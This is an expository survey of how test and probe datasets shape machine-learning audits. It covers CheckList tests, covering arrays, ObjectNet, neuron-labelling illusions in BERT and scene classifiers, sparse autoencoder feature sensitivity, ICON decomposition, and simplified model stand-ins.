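| Minimum functionality | Write simple sentences such as "I didn't love the food." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Change a place name in a tweet | The same judgement | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

Only the minimum-functionality test needs labelled answers. The other two compare the model's outputs before and after a change, so testers can use large collections of unlabelled text.

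Templates produce many test sentences at once. With three ways to say "didn't", four positive verbs and five nouns, a template yields 60 sentences. CheckList also uses a language model, RoBERTa, to suggest words for the gaps. For "I really ___ the flight", its suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", but also "regret", so a person has to sort them before using them in a test with fixed labels.

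A test for negation can also fail for reasons unrelated to negation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services and two research models on neutral sentences with and without "not". These are the failure rates:

| System | "That is a private aircraft." and similar | "This aircraft is not private." and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Google | 7.6% | 39.6% |
| Amazon | 4.8% | 74.2% |
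| BERT | 94.6% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa | 81.8% | 95.4% |

The commercial services failed much more often when the sentence contained a negation. BERT and RoBERTa did badly with or without one, because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Their failure rates on the negated sentences are therefore weak evidence of how they handle negation, and an auditor who tested only negated sentences would miss this.

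Another test isolates a stereotype in a BERT model that answers questions about a passage. The passage says that one person is not a doctor and another is, and the question asks who is a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. The wording was otherwise the same, so the difference must come from the names and the job.

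To see whether CheckList helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues split 18 people into three equal groups and gave them two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions.

| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Abilities covered | Significant bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

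Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could be due to chance with only six people per group. Even so, the researchers report that people without templates often missed bugs because their examples were too similar, even when they were testing the right ability.

### Covering every pair of factors

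Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two unusual conditions are combined. Testing every combination would find them, but ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) describes how software testers use covering arrays to reduce the number of tests. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once.

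Ten yes-or-no factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 180 combinations. Six tests can cover all of them. In the table, "no" under "Cow" means a camel, and "no" under "Sand" means grass. The last column shows whether the cow-or-camel classifier labels the photograph correctly.

| Test | Cow | Sand | Close-up | Side view | Fence | Person | Blur | Tree | Rain | Night | Answer |
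|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | wrong |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | wrong |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | wrong |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | right |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | right |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | wrong |

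Every factor is "no" in test 1, so that test covers "no" and "no" for every pair. Each factor is "yes" in three of the other five tests, and no two factors have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so both factors in every pair are "yes" in at least one test. Since the sets differ, each factor in a pair is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Six combinations chosen at random would miss about 32 of the 180 pairs of values on average.

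If two values always cause a failure when they occur together, at least one of the six tests will fail, but the tests may not show which pair is responsible. Here the classifier fails when "Cow" and "Sand" have the same value, but "Fence" and "Person" match in exactly the same tests, and so do "Tree" and "Rain". To find the cause, the auditor can return to test 2 and change one factor at a time. The classifier gets only two of the ten resulting photographs right, the one with a different animal and the one with different ground.

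The six tests also don't measure how often the classifier fails in use, because the designer chose them to cover pairs. The classifier gets four of the six wrong, or 67%, compared with 2% of the photographs that users send.

The six tests can miss failures that depend on three factors. Three yes-or-no factors have eight combinations of values, so six tests must leave out at least two. For example, none of the six shows a cow on sand at night. A classifier that failed only under those conditions would pass every test but fail on 128 of the 1,024 combinations. Covering every combination of values for any three factors takes more tests, and some combinations may be impossible. Dola gives the example of a car that can't be in gear unless the key is in the ignition.

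### Random assignment in ObjectNet

A test can also vary several factors at once and still separate their effects, provided the factors vary independently. If testers choose the room and the camera angle separately at random for each photograph, pictures of kitchens and bedrooms will have roughly the same mix of angles. A large enough difference in accuracy between kitchens and bedrooms is then evidence that the room matters.

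Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) used this approach to build *ObjectNet*, a test set of 50,000 photographs. They asked online workers to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, a program chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. The team discarded about 48% of the 95,824 images submitted, often because workers without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

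The researchers tested six image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 kinds of object that also appear in ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same kinds of object. In a preliminary check, people correctly identified the objects in a scene about 95% of the time.

To see how much each factor mattered, Barbu and colleagues compared its best and worst settings for one classifier. The gap was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. However, they ranked the settings separately for each kind of object before averaging. This produces a gap even when a factor has no effect, because some settings will score higher than others by chance. There were about 160 photographs of each kind of object, or 40 per room, and the classifier got 29% of them right, so chance alone would produce a gap of very roughly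 12 to 15 points between rooms. Measuring the gap on fresh photographs would have avoided this problem.

The overall drop may also have causes that Barbu and colleagues did not control. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes them for running the classifiers on cluttered scenes instead of cropping each picture to the object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that the ImageNet pictures used for training are less cluttered. The researchers argue that the difficulty comes from the factors they varied. Retraining a classifier's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy only from 29% to 39%, whereas eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on other collections. But eight pictures per class might also be too few for a classifier to learn to handle clutter.

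Later studies isolated rotation by using computer models of objects. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) kept only objects that a standard classifier recognised at least 90% of the time near their usual position, so that classifier's failures at other angles are unlikely to come from unfamiliar objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) also removed the background, so any difference between an object's usual and rotated views must come from the rotation. The researchers chose half of the rotated views because they fooled one network, which could make networks look worse than they are. On the other half, people were nearly always right, while the best network trained only on images scored 82%. Most vision-language models were also less robust than people, but Google's Gemini was an exception.

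### Learning the factors from data

Designers can vary only the factors they think of. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, testers without a list of abilities to test covered fewer than half as many abilities as those with one. A Microsoft team that used CheckList on its own product also came up with tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as tests of hashtags like "#IHateYou".

Dola's alternative is to learn the factors from the training data with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. For handwritten digits, one number might reflect the slant and another the thickness of the strokes. Dola uses these numbers in a measure called input distribution coverage, or IDC. The calculation has four steps:

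1. Discard test images that do not resemble the training data.
2. Encode the remaining images and ignore any numbers that carry almost no information.
3. Divide the range of each number into intervals, 20 in most of the experiments.
4. Calculate the share of all plausible three-way combinations of intervals that appear in the test set.

With six numbers and 20 intervals, there are 160,000 three-way combinations before the implausible ones are removed.

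Dola tested IDC on simple computer-generated shapes whose size, position and other features were known. In one comparison, a test set with shapes of two sizes had a median coverage of 60.64%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.93%, while adding about 221,000 images of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.16%. Across all features, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was an exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

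Dola also reports correlations of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of misclassified images. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because each test set contained all the images from the previous one plus some new ones, so neither coverage nor the number of mistakes could fall. The correlations of about 0.3 for geometric diversity came from a harder test, which used separate random samples of equal size. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl evaluated a similar measure that counts combinations of all the learned numbers at once. They found it better than measures based on a network's internal structure for building balanced test sets, though those sets revealed slightly fewer failures. Results for all the measures depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings.

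A second tool, CIT4DNN, generates images to cover the combinations. It builds a covering array from the intervals, picks a point for each row and decodes it into an image. An auditor can get rare combinations by restricting the points to a low-probability range. Dola's motivating example is a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. CIT4DNN achieves 100% coverage by IDC's measure, but it selects images to achieve that coverage, so the score doesn't show that they reveal more failures.

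Learned factors may not match the ones an auditor cares about. Dola notes that one number can combine several features. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the encoder might represent both the cow and the grass with a single number, and a test set could then reach full coverage without including a cow on sand. The filter for unrealistic images might also discard such a photograph because it is unlike the training data. Filters also vary in which images they classify as realistic. Of 2,000 images that other tools had generated from CIFAR-10, three filters accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845.

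Generated tests need some filtering because test generators can produce images unlike anything the network is meant to handle. In tests of one digit classifier, a generator's unrealistic images activated 55.8% of the neurons and its realistic ones 38.5%, so the unrealistic images made the testing look more thorough. The decoder also doesn't label its images, and a realistic digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have no correct label.

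## How the dataset changes the concepts a network appears to have learned

To find out which concepts a network has learned, researchers label its neurons and other internal units. They run the network on a probe dataset, find the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and name what those inputs have in common. A different dataset can lead to a different label for the same unit, and so change what an auditor concludes, even though the network hasn't changed.

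### Labelling a unit

Suppose one unit in the cow-or-camel classifier responds to grass. An auditor who doesn't know this runs the classifier on photographs from users and looks at ten that activate the unit. Cows appear in 98% of the users' photographs with grass, so there is about an 82% chance that all ten show cows. The auditor may well label the unit "cow".

If people have marked where each concept appears in the images, a program can choose a unit's label. NetDissect does this by comparing where the unit is active with where a concept is present. Its score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area where both occur divided by the area where at least one does. A perfect match scores 1, and NetDissect accepts a label that scores above 0.04. The table shows how two labels would score for the unit that responds to grass, counting whole photographs instead of areas.

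| Probe dataset | Score for "cow" | Score for "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Only cows on grass and camels on sand | 1 | 1 |
| The mix that users send | 0.96 | 1 |
| All four pairings in equal number | 0.33 | 1 |

Both labels score perfectly on the narrow dataset. On the users' mix, the correct label scores only slightly higher, and the difference depends on two photographs in a hundred. Even the balanced dataset helps only if somebody has marked the grass. Otherwise, the program could still label the unit "cow", because that label's score of 0.33 is far above the cut-off.

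### One neuron, three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that this problem is common in the language model BERT. They used four collections of text: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, 203,736 passages from Wikipedia in general, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each text, they recorded 768 activations from BERT's final layer, which together summarize the text.

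Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three text collections. On Quora, it responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had looked at only one of these collections would have had little reason to doubt the meaning they found there.

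To see how general this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern, such as a topic or sentence type. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 activations), and the rest contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.

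| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten at random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear theme in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron plays a special role in the network.

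Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report the share of neurons whose label changed between collections, but this average suggests that changes were frequent. If annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, a neuron shown with all four collections would have about 3.2 sets with a pattern, and most of those sets would add a new pattern. However, annotators sometimes named several patterns in one set, which would inflate the average. The sample was also small, with 25 sets in total and five to eight from each collection, enough to cover only about six neurons in all four.

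### Why the labels changed

The researchers offer three explanations, which can all apply at once. One is that each collection covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from based on BERT's activations, so the sentences that activate a neuron most in two collections come from different regions of the space of possible activations. When the researchers compared how strongly each neuron responded to its top ten sentences in different collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every sentence in one list activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other. The label based on the list with weaker activations therefore described sentences that would not have made the top ten of a combined collection.

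The first explanation covers why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The second is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction itself has no meaning. To test this, the team measured how far the similarities among a neuron's top sentences matched those between the sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are low, so neighbouring sentences may account for only part of the effect.

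The third explanation is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6, and people sometimes saw patterns in random sentences.

The 1% of Quora sentences that differed most from the others filled 48% of all the places in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers removed this 1%, and even when they removed the 10% that differed most.

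Some relationships between BERT's neurons and words hold across collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 22.7% to 29.6% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. Chance alone would produce this pattern for 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost none in all four. Looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find these relationships, because if a neuron is sensitive to ten concepts, each sentence may illustrate a different one.

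### One scene classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar changes in an image classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, first using 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and then 10,103 from the Pascal dataset. Both datasets mark objects and their parts.

Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly enough to get a label from both collections, 60 (49%) received very different labels according to the paper's main text, and 69 (56%) according to its appendix. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from different judgements about when two labels are similar. The table gives some of the results, with IoU scores in brackets.

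| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

Many of the labels fit poorly. "Tent" has a score of 0.042, so the overlap between tents and the neuron's active areas is about 4% of their combined area. This score just passes the cut-off, so part of the instability may come from accepting weak matches. But some labels with much higher scores, such as "bus" for neuron 257, also did not carry over.

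The researchers also compared concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that indicate whether a concept is present. For each of 32 concepts, they learned one vector from ADE20k and another from Pascal. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The paper reports a mean similarity between each concept's two vectors of 0.078 in its text and 0.087 in a table. For comparison, two random directions among this layer's 512 activations typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

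The vectors still worked well on the collections they came from, with average AUCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Many directions can separate the same images, so a low similarity between two vectors doesn't prove that they would disagree about a new photograph. Vectors learned from two halves of one collection would also differ by chance, so their similarity would be a useful baseline.

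Explanations of the classifier's outputs also changed with the dataset. With ADE20k, the main concepts linked to the output "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", the Pascal explanation included dogs, which appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The two datasets also show the same type of scene differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

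### Units with several meanings

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, do not explain most of these changes. A change could be harmless if, for example, a neuron responds to both pool tables and horses and each dataset revealed one of the two. But of the 69 neurons whose labels changed, only 7 scored above 0.04 for both concepts.

This check may miss some polysemantic neurons, because IoU is low for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of the total image area in a collection, and horses fill 0.1% of the total and always activate the neuron. The score for "horse" is then 0.1/5 = 0.02, which is below the cut-off. An auditor could test this directly by showing the network equal numbers of images of horses and pool tables.

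### Choosing the probe dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which tests whether a label holds outside the dataset that suggested it. If the "song meanings" neuron responds to dates in another dataset, the original label is at best incomplete. Agreement between datasets is less informative when they have the same gap. For example, if every cow in two sets of farm photographs is on grass, both sets would support the label "cow" for a unit that responds to grass.

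Ramaswamy and colleagues instead suggest a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This changes the question to what the unit responds to among the kinds of input the network learned from. To measure the resemblance, they propose keeping the network's internal features and retraining its final layer on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's original outputs. The retrained network matched those outputs on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with images similar to its training data. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model an explanation can account for, because the labelled concepts contain less information than the network's own features.

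A dataset that closely resembles the training data also keeps its misleading links, such as the one between cows and grass.

Another approach is to start with a small seed set and add examples of concepts it lacks, to find out what else the unit responds to. For a unit labelled "cow", the auditor might add a photograph of a cow on sand, which leaves the unit inactive, and then one of a camel on grass, which activates it. The new label would be "grass". A photograph of a green carpet could then show whether "green" fits better. Each addition tests the current label, but only against concepts that the auditor, or a program that suggests inputs, can come up with. The auditor can also learn little from the finished set about how often the unit is active in ordinary use.

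An auditor could combine these approaches, for example by labeling units on data close to the training set, checking the labels on other datasets, and expanding a seed set for the units that matter most.

### Testing whether a label fits

A candidate label can be too narrow or too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined whether the scores researchers use can detect either problem. The table illustrates this for the unit that responds to grass, on a dataset with equal numbers of all four pairings. Recall is the share of photographs activating the unit that fit the label, and precision is the share of photographs fitting the label that activate the unit.

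| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cow on grass" (too narrow) | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| "Grass" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "Animal" (too broad) | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision does the same for "cow on grass". IoU gives a perfect score only to "grass".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for any scoring method:

- **Missing labels:** Start with a label that fits the unit, and randomly remove the concept from half of the inputs marked as having it. The score should fall.
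- **Extra labels:** Randomly mark the concept on other inputs until twice as many have it. The score should fall here too.

A method passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the units in each test, with both real networks and idealised units. Five of 18 methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. Perhaps the most common check is to show people only the most activating inputs and ask whether the label fits, which amounts to measuring recall. This check's score never fell in the extra-labels test, because extra labels on other inputs cannot affect it.

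The choice of inputs can also make an otherwise sound method fail. Correlation passed the extra-labels test with randomly chosen inputs, as its score fell for 99.9% of real units. The score fell for only 60.3% when half of the inputs were random and half were among the most activating, a common way to save effort with language models. The researchers also compared methods on units whose function they already knew. Correlation was the best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, with a score of 0.88 out of 1, but it scored only 0.66 with the half-and-half sample.

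Random sampling requires many inputs to test units that are rarely active. If a unit responds to one input in 1,000, an auditor needs about 25,000 random inputs to see 25 that activate it. Yet weak scoring methods fail most often on these units. When a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every method except recall passed the idealised version of the extra-labels test.

The researchers stress that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend scoring a label on data that was not used to choose it.

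### Features that miss some of their inputs

In much recent work, researchers label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features, using only a few of them for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning. The autoencoder learns these features from data, so the choice of dataset affects them before anyone labels them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how dataset choices can bias the list of features, how people can read too much into those features, and how the resulting claims can shape the next dataset. It adds that failing to find a clean feature does not show that the model lacks the concept, because the dataset or the autoencoder's settings may be wrong.

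The inputs that activate a feature most strongly cannot show whether it fails to activate on similar inputs. For example, every text that activates a feature may be a harmful request, while many other harmful requests leave it inactive. To study this problem, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

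To measure a feature's sensitivity, the researchers collected 15 short texts that activate it and had a language model write ten new texts like them. For example, if the collected texts all mentioned watermelons, the new ones would too. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. The researchers gave the language model only the examples, without a written description of the feature, because a poor description could have led it to write the wrong kind of text.

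The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret by a standard automated score, 82 (6.1%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (1.7%) on at most a fifth. Most of the features were therefore fairly reliable, but an auditor who used one of the 82 as a detector would miss many of the inputs it seems to detect.

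The new texts could have been poor imitations, so the researchers also had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. Of 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature, people rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of real activating texts as indistinguishable from the examples.

Autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature, such as "algebra", can activate in place of a general one, such as "maths". A longer list of features may therefore give more detail but make some labels less reliable.

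Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any feature that appeared too rarely to supply 15 examples or that often stopped responding when the surrounding text was shortened. This removed 79% of the features they sampled from the largest autoencoders, compared with 51% from autoencoders with 65,000 features. The sensitivity of rare features, which might matter most to an auditor looking for unusual behaviour, remains largely unknown.

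### The cost of a longer concept list

Labels can only come from the list of concepts, which is a reason to include many, but a longer list also contains more concepts that the network may not use. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts were often harder for a simple classifier to learn than the outputs they were supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". This makes it doubtful that the network first recognises these objects and then uses them to identify the room.

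Long lists also make the explanations harder to read. In a user study by the same researchers, participants spent longer on each image as the list grew.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
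| Example images only | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Participants chose among four possible outputs, and the researchers used only images for which the explanation gave the correct output, so anyone who recognised every concept would have predicted every output correctly. Going from 8 to 32 concepts nearly tripled the time participants took without improving their predictions. When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

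Longer lists of concepts can also make the results less accurate. Many methods test one concept at a time by checking whether a simple classifier, called a linear probe, can detect it from a network's activations. If grass usually appears with cows in the test images, a probe may detect "cow" in a network that responds only to grass. Each additional concept tested adds another chance of a false positive like this.

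Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, present a method that considers all the concepts together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for:

1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. The list of concepts also includes the correct output.
2. Remove what these combinations account for and repeat the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds very little.
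3. Divide the variation explained by each pair among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Later concepts get credit only for what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

The shares, including the unexplained part, add up to 100%. If the unexplained part is large, a concept may be missing from the list, or the network may represent a concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

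The team tested ICON on simulated images for which they could calculate each concept's true share of the variation. They measured error on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. As the number of concepts grew from 5 to 100, ICON's error in the layer before the output stayed near 0.20, while the errors of the other methods rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. The test gave ICON some advantage because ICON estimates shares of variation, whereas probes measure something else. At the output, an older statistical method did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

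A test with skin-cancer images shows how correlations in the probe dataset can mislead an auditor. Rane and colleagues trained a network without any images that showed the edge of a microscope lens. They then added this mark to melanoma images in the probe dataset, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on the mark, yet the linear probe gave it up to 12% of the total importance, and this share grew with the correlation. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. When the researchers trained other networks on images with the mark, ICON gave it up to 43% at the output, so ICON does detect the mark when a network relies on it.

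ICON also produced shorter lists of important concepts for real medical networks. One network used brain scans to predict whether people were binge drinkers, with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained it on data in which sex had no link to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The linear probe had also ranked sex highly, but along with several health-related concepts, so the auditor had more to check.

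ICON cannot identify a concept that is missing from the list, and it cannot separate concepts that always occur together in the data. The auditor of the cow-or-camel classifier would therefore still need an image of a cow on sand to separate the animal from the background.

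## When an explanation that fits one dataset fails on another

Researchers also try to explain how a network calculates its outputs. They often replace the network, or one part of it, with a simpler stand-in that a person can follow, and measure how closely the two match, which is called the explanation's faithfulness. A faithfulness score depends on the inputs used to measure it, just as a neuron's label can change with the probe dataset. A stand-in can match the network on a test set and differ from it on other inputs, as happened between D'Amour and colleagues' copies of one image classifier.

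### Directions that hardly vary

Researchers often simplify activations with singular value decomposition (SVD). The activations for one input form a vector. SVD finds the direction that accounts for the largest part of the vectors' total squared length, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Researchers keep the first few directions and discard the rest.

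Suppose a better cow-or-camel classifier recognises the animal both by day and by night. One of its layers has two activations, u and v, and the classifier outputs "cow" when u + v is above zero. A researcher builds a stand-in that uses only u.

| Photographs | u | v | Same answer from the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 or −1 | Between −0.1 and 0.1 | 100% |
| Night | Between −0.1 and 0.1 | 1 or −1 | About 50% |

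If the daytime values of v are evenly spread, v accounts for only about 0.3% of the squared length, so it looks safe to discard. Without v, the stand-in still matches the classifier on every daytime photograph, so no daytime test would detect the difference. With equal numbers of day and night photographs, u and v would account for equal shares of the squared length, and the researcher would have no reason to discard either.

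### A model of balanced brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found this kind of problem in small language models. They trained the models on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then tested how well the models predicted a closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. To do this correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

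The models were two-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer had one attention head, which draws information from earlier positions. The head calculates two vectors for each position, a query and a key. An earlier position's score is the dot product of its key and the current position's query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The head in the second layer gave most of its attention to the matching bracket.

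The researchers simplified that head's 32-dimensional queries and keys and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one version, they used SVD on vectors from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the leading directions. In another, they clustered the vectors and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. They compared the simplified versions with the originals on several kinds of new sequences.

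| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Agreement of the SVD stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Order of opening and closing brackets seen in training, with different bracket types | 100% | Nearly 100% with only four dimensions |
| Order not seen in training | Nearly 100% | Much lower |
| Brackets nested up to 20 deep | About 75% | Lower than on seen structures |

A researcher who tested only seen structures would have concluded that four dimensions explain the head. The leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. On short sequences with new structures, the stand-in tended to attend an even number of positions too far back. At depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training data, a stand-in with eight dimensions did badly on cases that the original handled well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra directions for deep brackets,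 and that SVD drops these directions when the data contain only shallow brackets.

The test on seen structures was unusually easy because its sequences were at most 30 symbols long, much shorter than the training sequences. The researchers also drew fresh sequences at random from the same source as the training data. Almost all of these had new structures, and the results nearly matched those for long sequences in the second row. An ordinary random test set would therefore have exposed that gap, but not the errors at greater depth.

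Another simplification, one-hot attention, gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original model on every test except at greater nesting depths, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over others. An auditor who studied the one-hot version would therefore overestimate how well the model handles deep nesting. One-hot attention isn't fitted to any data, so more varied fitting data would not solve this problem, and only a test on deep sequences reveals it.

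### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified versions agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

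The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The head seems to copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and making whatever followed it more likely. The gap was smaller for spaces and the fixed vocabulary of Java, perhaps because nearby characters are enough to predict them.

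Some simplifications did carry over. There was no gap on Java functions with more deeply nested brackets, possibly because code written by people offers other clues to the right bracket. There was also no gap when models turned instructions into commands and the test used the verb "jump" in new combinations. Earlier work had found that models that succeed on such tests represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would cover it too.

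These experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time. Fitting a simplification to more varied data might close some gaps, but a direction that accounts for little of the variation can still matter to the output.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers also test explanations by intervening on a network, such as by switching off one part, and often report the average effect over a dataset. Suppose they switch off a part and measure how much the model's score for the right answer changes on each of 100 prompts. Three very different patterns of change can give the same average.

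| Effect on individual prompts | Average change |
|---|---|
| The score falls by 1 on all 100 | −1 |
| The score falls by 2 on 50 and stays the same on 50 | −1 |
| The score falls by 3 on 60 and rises by 2 on 40 | −1 |

In the last case, the part seems to help the model on average, although it hurts on 40% of the prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes a real example of the middle pattern. Averaged over all the prompts, a feature from a sparse autoencoder seemed important for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". But the feature played a part only when the giver's name came first, as in "When John and Mary".

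Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour, often have the opposite effect. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors from every type of training prompt had the intended effect on average across the datasets, but 29 to 43% of samples moved the wrong way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported datasets in which almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. In some datasets, much of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or option B.

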